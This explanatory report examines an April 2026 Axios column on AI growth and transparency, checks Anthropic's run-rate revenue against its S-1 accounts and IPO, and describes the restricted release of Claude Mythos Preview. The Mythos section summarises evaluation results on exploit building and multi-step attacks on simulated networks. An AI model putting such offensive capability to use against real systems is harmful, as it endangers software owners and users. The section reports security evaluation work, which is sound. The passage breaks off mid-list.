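# Anthropic's revenue surge and the Axios warning on declining AI transparency (April 2026)

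## What the Axios column said

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chatbot, a programming tool called Claude Code, and software sold by other businesses. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are frontier AI labs, which means they build frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its sales had more than tripled since the end of 2025. In the same week, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the general public.

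On April 29, 2026, the news outlet Axios published *We've been warned* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column that joined these two developments to four others and presented all six as a warning. Jim VandeHei, the outlet's chief executive, wrote it with Mike Allen, his Axios co-founder. The column led that morning's Axios AM newsletter under the heading "1 big thing", and the full text ran on the outlet's website as part of its *Behind the Curtain* series. Both versions open with a list of six short claims and close with the same conclusion, but only the website version has the longer paragraphs supporting each claim. The newsletter directed readers to the website for those.

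### The six facts

"Six facts. No hyperbole. All in the past 60 days," the column begins. The facts, in order:

1. AI is "the fastest-growing product category in world history."
2. One of the latest models is so powerful that its maker will not release it to the public.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic say that their most powerful coding models "are now building themselves."
4. AI companies are becoming less transparent as their models become more powerful, and "the federal government requires zero transparency."
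5. Resentment of AI is building fast. In early April there were two attacks in one week on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.
6. This year's fall in software shares erased $2 trillion, as investors realised which human tasks the latest models would wipe out.

The claims about the attacks and the share prices have little to do with disclosure or oversight, but they are the easiest of the six to check against news reports, and neither is fully accurate.

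The firebombing took place early on Friday, April 10, when a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. He had written about AI's purported risk to humanity and had come to San Francisco intending to kill Altman, according to authorities cited in the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He then went to OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair, saying he wanted "to burn it down and kill anyone inside", according to the FBI complaint cited in Gold's CNN report, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s house charged with attempted murder*. Nobody was hurt. Officers also found a document listing the purported names and addresses of AI chief executives and investors, Local News Matters (2026) reported. VandeHei and Allen's account matches these reports, though they state as fact some of what prosecutors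 had only alleged.

The evidence for the "second attack" is much weaker. *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (San Francisco Police Department, 2026) says that a car drove past a residence in the same neighbourhood in the early hours of April 12, at about the time of "possible shots fired". Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm and did not mention Altman. The next morning an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was a target. VandeHei and Allen may have relied on the first local report, which had a passenger firing from a car that had stopped near Altman's property, but they wrote that someone "drove by Altman's home and shot at it" sixteen days after OpenAI's statement.

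The column also blurs the order of events. Its opening list puts both attacks before a "shaken" Altman writing that fear of AI "is justified". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* shows that Altman wrote his blog post on the Friday afternoon, between the firebombing and the gunfire.

The $2 trillion loss in software shares is a real estimate, but the column's full text gives the wrong timescale, "in 10 weeks". *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull* (Edwards, 2026) had already quoted the figure by February 10 from J.P. Morgan analysts, who meant a fall over twelve months. Software shares had dropped 34% from their peak, taking the sector from 12.0% of the S&P 500 to 8.4%. Edwards also confused the timescale by writing in his own voice that the whole $2 trillion had gone in the previous week. Part of the fall was very fast, and on February 5 Fortune (2026)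 put the loss among the software stocks in one exchange-traded fund at almost $1 trillion in seven days.

VandeHei and Allen added that the loss was bigger, relative to the market, than those of the dot-com bust or the 2008 financial crisis. J.P. Morgan called it the largest "non-recessionary" twelve-month fall in over 30 years. That ranking excludes recessions, so it can't support a comparison with 2008 or with the dot-com bust, which ran through the 2001 recession.

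The column's explanation of the losses also has a problem. J.P. Morgan's analysts mostly blamed worry about what new language models could do, made worse by investors rushing to cut their risk. They thought the market was pricing in worst-case scenarios that were unlikely to happen within three to six months, which means investors marked the shares down for damage they expected. The column's opening list gets this roughly right by referring to what investors "realized", but the longer paragraph attributes the losses to "AI agents" themselves.

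### How the claims change between the list and the detail

By contrast, the opening list states most of the other four facts more strongly than the paragraphs meant to support them do. People who read only the newsletter saw just the stronger versions.

VandeHei and Allen list AI as the fastest-growing product category in world history, but their supporting paragraph is about one company, Anthropic. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion in April 2026. To support the claim about the category, they would have needed to compare the combined sales of AI products with those of other categories, such as cars or smartphones. They offered only a remark in brackets that the railroad boom of the mid-1800s had been the benchmark "collectively", and gave no figures for it.

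The company-level claim can be traced to April 13, when VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Axios Pro Rata*, another of the outlet's newsletters, that he had looked for any company that had ever scaled "organic" revenue (from customers rather than acquisitions) as quickly at that level. "Couldn't find one," he wrote. His nearest candidates were OpenAI, at about $25 billion a year; Zoom, which roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic; and Google, which grew from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005. This is reasonable support for the modest claim that one well-placed journalist looked and found no match. Two weeks later, the column stated flatly that Anthropic is "the fastest-growing company in the history of American business", and it opened with a claim about a whole category and all of history.

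The shift is smaller on Mythos. "Won't release it to the public" in the opening list becomes "doesn't plan to release" in the supporting paragraph, which adds that access would "initially" go to 40 or more organisations to give people who defend computer systems a head start. Unlike the wording in the opening list, "initially" allows for wider access later.

The largest gap is in the claim about models "building themselves". It rests on three statements. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the code written inside Anthropic was AI-generated, the company said "We build Claude with Claude", and a senior OpenAI researcher said he no longer writes code by hand. These statements are about who types the code, and none of them rules out that a person still chooses what to build, directs the work and judges the result.

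The same paragraph undercuts the headline. VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher. They also reported that an Anthropic co-founder expected a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems, with little human help, build better successors that do the same. If that decision was still to come, models in April 2026 were not building themselves in the sense most readers would take from the list.

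The column makes its transparency claim in two forms. In its list, it says the federal government "requires zero transparency", which a single federal disclosure rule would refute. Later, in the detail, it says "There are no meaningful requirements to disclose details of how models are trained." This version covers only training, but it drops the word "federal", so it also takes in state and foreign law. It allows that some requirements may exist, so whether it is true depends on what counts as "meaningful". As further support, the column cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose.

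### "All in the past 60 days"

Sixty days before April 29 was February 28. The table sets the main items against that date.

| Item | Date | Within the 60 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic passes $30 billion in run-rate revenue | Announced in the week of April 6, 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Week of April 6, 2026 | Yes |
| Cherny's "pretty much 100%" | Late January 2026 | No |
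| Transparency index falls to 40 | December 2025 | No |
| Stanford's AI Index Report repeats that result | April 13, 2026 | Yes |
| Firebombing of Altman's home | April 10, 2026 | Yes |
| $2 trillion fall in software shares | In print by February 10, 2026 | No |

The date of Cherny's remark most clearly contradicts the column's first line. Nolan (2026) reported the remark on January 29, and VandeHei and Allen themselves dated it to "late January" later in the column.

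VandeHei and Allen took the transparency score from the AI Index Report, Stanford's annual survey of AI, which came out on Monday, April 13 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Although the report was new, the score it repeated was more than four months old when the column appeared.

The column's series starts in 2024, but its growth figures are well supported for the period covered here. An earlier item by VandeHei puts Anthropic at $19 billion in early March, so about $11 billion of the rise came within that period.

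None of this makes any of the claims false, but it weakens the impression that everything happened at once. VandeHei and Allen relied on that impression in their closing, where they wrote of six facts "together, in a 60-day window".

### What kind of text it is

The column is opinion built on reported facts. VandeHei and Allen write as "we", present the piece as a sequel to their "wake-up call" to business leaders a year earlier, and compare the moment to the dawn of the Atomic Age. They also refer to viral AI writing from the previous year or so, including "AI 2027", an imagined path to superhuman AI from a project led by a former OpenAI researcher, and a Citrini Research essay about an economic crisis in 2028. They write that such pieces are probably wrong, but that nobody can promise they are. The column uses its six facts to give readers firmer evidence than these scenarios, so it matters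 that several of the facts are less firm than they appear.

Axios also has a commercial tie to OpenAI, one of the companies in the column. In January 2025 Axios (2025) announced a three-year deal under which OpenAI would pay for Axios's expansion into four cities, ChatGPT would answer questions with attributed summaries of Axios stories, and Axios could build products with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI (2025) confirmed the partnership and the funding the same day and quoted VandeHei. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) found that the deal covered thirteen local newsletters by August 2026 and that Axios does not mention it in most of its coverage of OpenAI. VandeHei and Allen did not mention it in this column either, though they quoted Altman at length and with sympathy.

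They should have. Still, the piece doesn't seem to be a favour to OpenAI, since it describes a competitor's growth and criticises the whole industry for secrecy. VandeHei's own enthusiasm for AI probably explains the tone better. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that he has little time for "AI deniers", and he talks to Claude on long hikes.

### The conclusion VandeHei and Allen drew

Axios wrote that the six facts together describe "a technology whose growth, power and risk have outrun the public's understanding", and that its builders "are saying so, in their own words". The last part is true, but it was not new in April 2026. Platformer pointed out that in 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

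The conclusion is about what the public understands, which is different from what companies disclose or what the government oversees. A company could publish everything about a model without most people understanding it any better. The column's argument about disclosure and federal oversight rests on two of its facts, not on its closing sentence. The first is the transparency claim, which includes the falling score and the lack of federal requirements. The second is the account of Mythos, where VandeHei and Allen observed that no regulator had forced Anthropic to hold the model back and that "Others might not do the same." That observation appears only in the full text, so of the two, newsletter readers saw only the transparency claim.

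## What the $30 billion revenue figure measured

The $30 billion in the Axios column is run-rate revenue, the amount Anthropic would take in over twelve months if sales stayed at the level of the preceding few weeks. The company had not earned $30 billion in total since its founding.

Anthropic (2026) gave the $30 billion figure on April 6, in an announcement about a deal with Google and Broadcom for computing capacity. By then, more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year at their current pace, twice as many as in February. The announcement did not include a formula for calculating the revenue figure or any financial accounts.

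Anthropic's accounts appeared six months later in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An S-1 is the prospectus that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. It must include recognised revenue, meaning sales counted under accounting rules for a stated past period. Anyone can use those figures to check whether the run rates Anthropic had been announcing were fair.

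### How Anthropic calculates it

No accounting rule defines a run rate, and many companies multiply their latest month of sales by 12. Anthropic's method became known on May 31, when the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted a description that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had obtained from an unnamed source. Anthropic confirmed the method in an amendment to its S-1 on November 10, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats the calculation from that amendment.

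The method treats two kinds of sale separately. Some customers pay for usage, so their bill depends on how much text the models read and write for them. Others pay a fixed subscription each month. The formula is:

run-rate revenue = (usage sales in the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. A 28-day window always contains four weekends, so the figure doesn't vary with month length or the number of weekends, as a monthly total would.

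Anthropic has not published the split between usage and subscriptions for April. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports from the S-1 that usage supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the same split held in early April, $24 billion of the $30 billion came from usage and $6 billion from subscriptions. Dividing $24 billion by 13 gives about $1.85 billion of usage in 28 days, and dividing $6 billion by 12 gives $0.5 billion of subscriptions in a month. The $30 billion figure was therefore projected from roughly $2.35 billion in sales.

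The multiplication makes the figure sensitive to unusual weeks, because each extra dollar of usage in the window adds $13 to the run rate. In late May, Willison (2026) cited an Axios report in which an unnamed consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after failing to set usage limits for its employees. If that spending fell within one 28-day window, it would have added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run rate, even though the client presumably set limits soon afterwards.

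Anthropic lists several such weaknesses in the S-1. Ehsan notes that the figure can swing with holiday usage and can include money from customers Anthropic later finds breaking its usage policies. It also rests on internal data that nobody outside the company has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

The run rate can also be too low, an error that gets less attention. It is based on the previous four weeks of sales, so when sales are climbing fast, it is already out of date on the day the company announces it.

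### The run rates against the accounts

Anthropic usually announced its run rate alongside other news, such as new funding. The table gives the main figures from the end of 2024 to October 2026.

| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | Above $30 billion |
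| May 2026 | Above $47 billion |
| Summer 2026 | Above $65 billion |
| October 31, 2026 | About $81 billion |

The February and May figures come from funding announcements that Willison quoted, and the early March figure comes from VandeHei. The summer figure appears in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, and Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, dates it to July.

The recognised figures are much smaller because they cover shorter or earlier periods. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), which Sacra splits into $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second. Anthropic added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion in an amendment on November 2. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. That was twelve times the 2024 figure, according to Reuters, cited by Dina (2026)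 in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four makes it comparable to an annual run rate. The fairest comparison is with the run rate from around the middle of that quarter, because the quarter's revenue averages over all three months.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Times four | Run rate around mid-quarter | Run rate around the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | – | $9 billion |
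| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion | $30 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion | $65 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | Above $65 billion | $71 billion |

(The fourth-quarter revenue is the 2025 total less Sacra's figure for the first nine months. The $71 billion is Ehsan's calculation for September 30.)

The later accounts support the announced run rates. In the second and third quarters, the mid-quarter run rate was within a few percent of what the accounts showed. In the first quarter, the accounts showed more revenue than February's run rate implied, because so much of the growth came in March. Linear interpolation between the announced run rates gives an average of about $16 billion for that quarter, which implies sales of about $4 billion, while Anthropic recognised $4.7 billion. If it had been inflating its run rates,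 the accounts would have fallen short of them.

Anthropic recognised $28.5 billion in revenue between the start of April and the end of September, so in six months it nearly reached the $30 billion that its April announcement implied for a full year.

This partly settles an argument from the spring. Willison reported that the writer Ed Zitron was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion, and that other people dismissed the numbers because they came from Anthropic. Willison replied that Anthropic had put them in fundraising announcements, where a lie would be securities fraud, and that an S-1 would expose a lie anyway. He was right about the S-1, although the accounts in it are still Anthropic's own and its cover page states that the SEC has not judged the prospectus's accuracy. But a company faces far more legal risk over a false prospectus than over an optimistic blog post.

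Anthropic's recognised revenue for the fifteen months from January 2025 to March 2026 adds up to about $9.3 billion, so the $30 billion figure doesn't mean the company had earned that much. VandeHei and Allen correctly wrote "annualized", but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily take $1 billion, $9 billion and $30 billion for yearly sales.

### Gross and net revenue

OpenAI raised a different objection, about what counts as a sale. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where businesses already buy computing power. The cloud company keeps part of what its customers pay for Claude.

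Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $15 (an invented share). A company reporting gross revenue records $100 of revenue and $15 of expenses, while one reporting net revenue records $85 of revenue and no expense. Both have $85 left, so the choice doesn't affect profit, but the first company reports almost 18% more revenue.

*Anthropic, First Read* (Collins, 2026) confirmed from the S-1 that Anthropic reports its cloud-marketplace sales gross, counting the full amount customers pay. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners such as Microsoft. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the correct method depends on whether a company is the "principal" or the "agent" in the sale. The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, while the agent only arranges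 the sale. Anthropic considers itself the principal. McKenna said two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and what they argue to the SEC.

Over the weekend before April 14, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent employees a memo that The Verge obtained. Dresser wrote that Anthropic used "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is" and put the overstatement at about $8 billion, Gizmodo reported. Fortune (2026) gave the same figure. The complaint concerned the revenue Anthropic shares with Amazon and Google, which are also Anthropic investors, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*.

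VandeHei had just told readers that Anthropic, at $30 billion, had passed OpenAI, at about $25 billion. The $8 billion adjustment was large enough to reverse that order, because it would lower Anthropic's figure to $22 billion.

A source familiar with Anthropic's finances later gave Axios a much lower estimate, saying that switching to net reporting would cut the company's revenue by about 6 to 10%. On $30 billion, that is $1.8 billion to $3 billion, which would have left Anthropic with $27 billion or more in April, still ahead of OpenAI. By the summer, when Anthropic's figure was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, the same adjustment would have left Anthropic ahead by roughly $19 billion to $21 billion.

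The anonymous source familiar with the company's finances could well want its revenue to look good, so the estimate needs checking, and the S-1 allows two checks. The first uses Nolan's report that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through the cloud marketplaces. The $8 billion overstatement Dresser claimed was 27% of the run rate. For half of the sales to produce an overstatement that large, the cloud companies would have had to keep more than half of what customers paid them for Claude. The 6 to 10% estimate implies that they kept about 12 to 20%, which is much easier to believe.

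The second check uses Anthropic's expenses. Anthropic records the cloud partners' share under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Franzen reports that Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, or about 19% of revenue. Even if all of that had gone to cloud companies, it would be less than 27%. Unless Anthropic books some of the partners' share elsewhere, Dresser's figure was too high.

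The dispute has little bearing on Anthropic's growth rate. If a company reports gross revenue throughout and the share of its sales that goes through partners stays about the same, its growth rate is about the same under either method. The difference in method does distort comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI, which people still often make without adjusting for it.

### Was it the fastest growth in American business?

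VandeHei and Allen's claim that no American company has ever grown faster only makes sense if it compares companies that started from a similar level of sales, because a firm with one customer can grow tenfold in a week by signing nine more. It must also be limited to organic growth, since a company can double its revenue overnight by buying a competitor of its own size. VandeHei's original search included both conditions.

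Besides OpenAI, Zoom and Google, VandeHei considered Snowflake, a data company, and Standard Oil. Snowflake had more than $400 million in run-rate revenue when it went public and was growing by over 100% a year, but it took a decade to reach $1 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) points out that Anthropic took three years, then added $29 billion in just over a year. Standard Oil is a strange choice because VandeHei cited the 34 years and a lot of strong-arming that John D. Rockefeller needed to get near-monopoly control of his industry, which is a matter of market share rather than sales growth.

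Google is the most useful comparison of the five. Its revenue rose about fifteenfold between 2002 and 2005, or roughly 2.5-fold each year. Anthropic's run rate rose thirtyfold in about fifteen months, from a higher starting point.

VandeHei went further and wrote that Anthropic covered nearly four times more ground in one quarter than Google did in those three years. He was comparing a $21 billion rise in Anthropic's run rate, which is projected from a few weeks of revenue, with a rise of about $5.6 billion in Google's full-year revenue. Anthropic's recognised quarterly revenue, multiplied by four, rose by about $10.8 billion between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, nearly twice Google's three-year rise. Neither comparison adjusts for inflation since 2005.

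The list also leaves out Moderna. As it delivered its Covid vaccine in the spring of 2021, its quarterly revenue more than doubled from an annual pace of around $7 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled twice in a row in 2026, the second time from an annual pace of $19 billion. VandeHei could fairly exclude Moderna because it sold mostly to governments, but its example shows that growth like this can reverse within a couple of years.

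The best independent comparison is *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The paper concluded in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing "about as fast as, or faster than" any company of their size in history. It notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year. OpenAI had tripled its run rate in a year, and Anthropic had more than tripled its run rate in a single quarter.

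In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion, while OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year since reaching the same level. Epoch warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger, and that Anthropic's might already have slowed to sevenfold, but Anthropic's growth then sped up.

The column's claim is close to right if it refers only to large companies and organic sales. You and Bye's wording is better because it states the size condition and allows for a tie. VandeHei and Allen had the information they needed to write something similar.

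Usage pricing partly explains how Anthropic could triple its sales in a quarter without tripling its customers. Subscription software revenue grows when more people sign up. Claude increasingly works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, and each step uses the model again. As Sacra explains, a customer that hands over longer tasks therefore pays more, even with the same number of employees. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its launch and over $2.5 billion by February 2026, Futurum Group reports. Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were paying, on average, about nine times as much as a year earlier.

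### Profit, customers and the third quarter

A company's sales can grow while it loses money on each one, and for a long time Anthropic spent more than it took in. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company collected less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, that had risen to $2.08. Computing costs include training new models as well as serving customers, so the ratio is a poor measure of what Anthropic makes on an individual sale.

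Anthropic's operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million in the first half of 2026, down from $2.1 billion in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure combines a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter with a profit of $974 million in the second.

Anthropic then slipped to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic blamed this mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. However, revenue per dollar spent on computing fell to $1.72.

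Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that leaves out the donations and the shares it gives employees as pay. On that measure, it made $1.6 billion in the first half and about $2.5 billion in the third quarter. Leaving out the donation charges is reasonable if they are unusual, but excluding share-based pay is harder to defend because employees would want more cash without the shares.

The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half drew the most attention, but it is the least informative of the figures. About $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the right to those shares, and accounting rules require the company to record that increase as a loss. In effect, most of the reported loss came from investors valuing Anthropic much more highly. The same thing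 happened in 2025, when $34 billion of a $42 billion loss was an accounting charge, Dina reports, and again in the third quarter.

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, though Franzen points out that this was partly because of when customers paid and when bills fell due. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the cash flow that "Anthropic is profitable." That was fair for the second quarter but too generous for 2026 as a whole, because the first nine months add up to an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

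Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none supplied more than 10%. Anthropic seems to be growing less dependent on its top five, which supplied 21% in the third quarter, according to Sacra. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months.

Judging by its risk warnings, Anthropic is more worried about its reliance on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because those companies also compete with it. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that share is around $2 billion, which Anthropic might lose by enforcing its policies properly.

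Most of these customers can also leave or cut back at any time, because usage-based sales mostly come without long-term commitments, Franzen notes, whereas Anthropic's contracts for computing run for years. Tully counted $630 billion of such deals in the original S-1, of which 70% by value are non-cancellable. By November 10 the total for all purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, according to EconoTimes. The amount due in those twelve months is slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue, which comes to $67.8 billion. Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, but it bases its spending plans on sales continuing to grow fast.

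It is less clear now than it was in April whether they will. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Collins found that the third quarter was also the first in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Price cuts and contract discounts took away around $600 million. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to users disliking several of Anthropic's releases and being impressed by OpenAI's new model. He also mentions claims that usage is weak in summer, and he expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter.

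The first sign supports him. By Ehsan's calculation, the run rate rose about 14% in October, from $71 billion to $81 billion, after rising only from about $65 billion to $71 billion between July and the end of September. But the October figure covers one 28-day window and has all the weaknesses of the formula, and Anthropic warns in the S-1 that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Growth of 47% in a quarter would still be extraordinary for almost any other company of this size.

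### The November share sale

On June 1, a month after the Axios column, Anthropic (2026) started the formal process of selling shares by announcing that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1. It filed the public version on October 26 and amended it three times in the next few weeks. On November 17, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic still expected to price 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

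Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each on November 18, raising about $81 billion. A private sale at the same price, with buyers including Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, was to bring in another $26 billion. Together, the two sales made the initial public offering the largest on record. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and the price had fallen to about $107 by midday.

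In October the research firm New Constructs had valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, far below $2 trillion. Such estimates differ partly because investors start from different revenue figures. At $2 trillion, buyers were paying about 25 times October's run rate, or about 57 times the $35 billion in revenue that Anthropic had recognised in the year to September.

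## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision not to release it

On April 7, 2026, the day after Anthropic said its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion, it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was a general-purpose language model, like the Claude models already on sale, but it was far better at breaking into software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations for defensive work and had no plans to make it generally available.

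Anthropic called the defensive programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software, for a total of more than 50. VandeHei and Allen's figure of 40 or more is too low, perhaps because Axios counted the eleven partners among the 40.

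Participants were to search their own products and open-source code for flaws and fix them before anyone else had a model this good. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

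Anthropic said it limited the model's release because of its skill with software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. It wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. To take advantage of a flaw, an attacker needs a working method, called an exploit. Six weeks later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks.

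No rule, including Anthropic's own, required the company to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from the model acting against its users' wishes, and from automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic was mostly concerned about hacking, and that was the danger it had in mind when people called Mythos "too dangerous to release".

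### What the tests found

Anthropic published most of its evidence on the day of the announcement, in the system card and a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

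| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a short description, one try each | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into working exploits | 181 successes and 29 partial ones | 2 successes in several hundred tries |
| OSS-Fuzz | Cause the most serious crash possible, starting from about 7,000 points in open-source software | 10 complete takeovers | None |
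| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network | 3 of 10 attempts completed, 22 steps on average | None completed, 16 steps on average |

The biggest jump was in the Firefox result. According to the system card, the test consists of 250 trials, five for each of 50 types of crash. If the 181 successes came from those trials, the success rate was 72%. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections, so a success did not mean taking over a real user's computer. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could use four flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

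Anthropic put more weight on flaws that nobody had known about, because a model can't have memorised those from its training data. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. Outside security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

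In April, though, outsiders couldn't check most of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that they could later prove they had them at the time.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any puzzle at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack on The Last Ones, the institute's simulated network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

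The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network, but couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. A month later, a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

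Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most useful check on the accusation of hype. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

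The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

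So the evidence supports Anthropic's concern about exploits better than it supports the claim that drew the most attention, the thousands of new vulnerabilities.

### Four ways not to release a model

A restricted release gives a model only to selected organisations instead of the general public. Journalists often describe this as "not releasing" a model, but that phrase also covers other arrangements:

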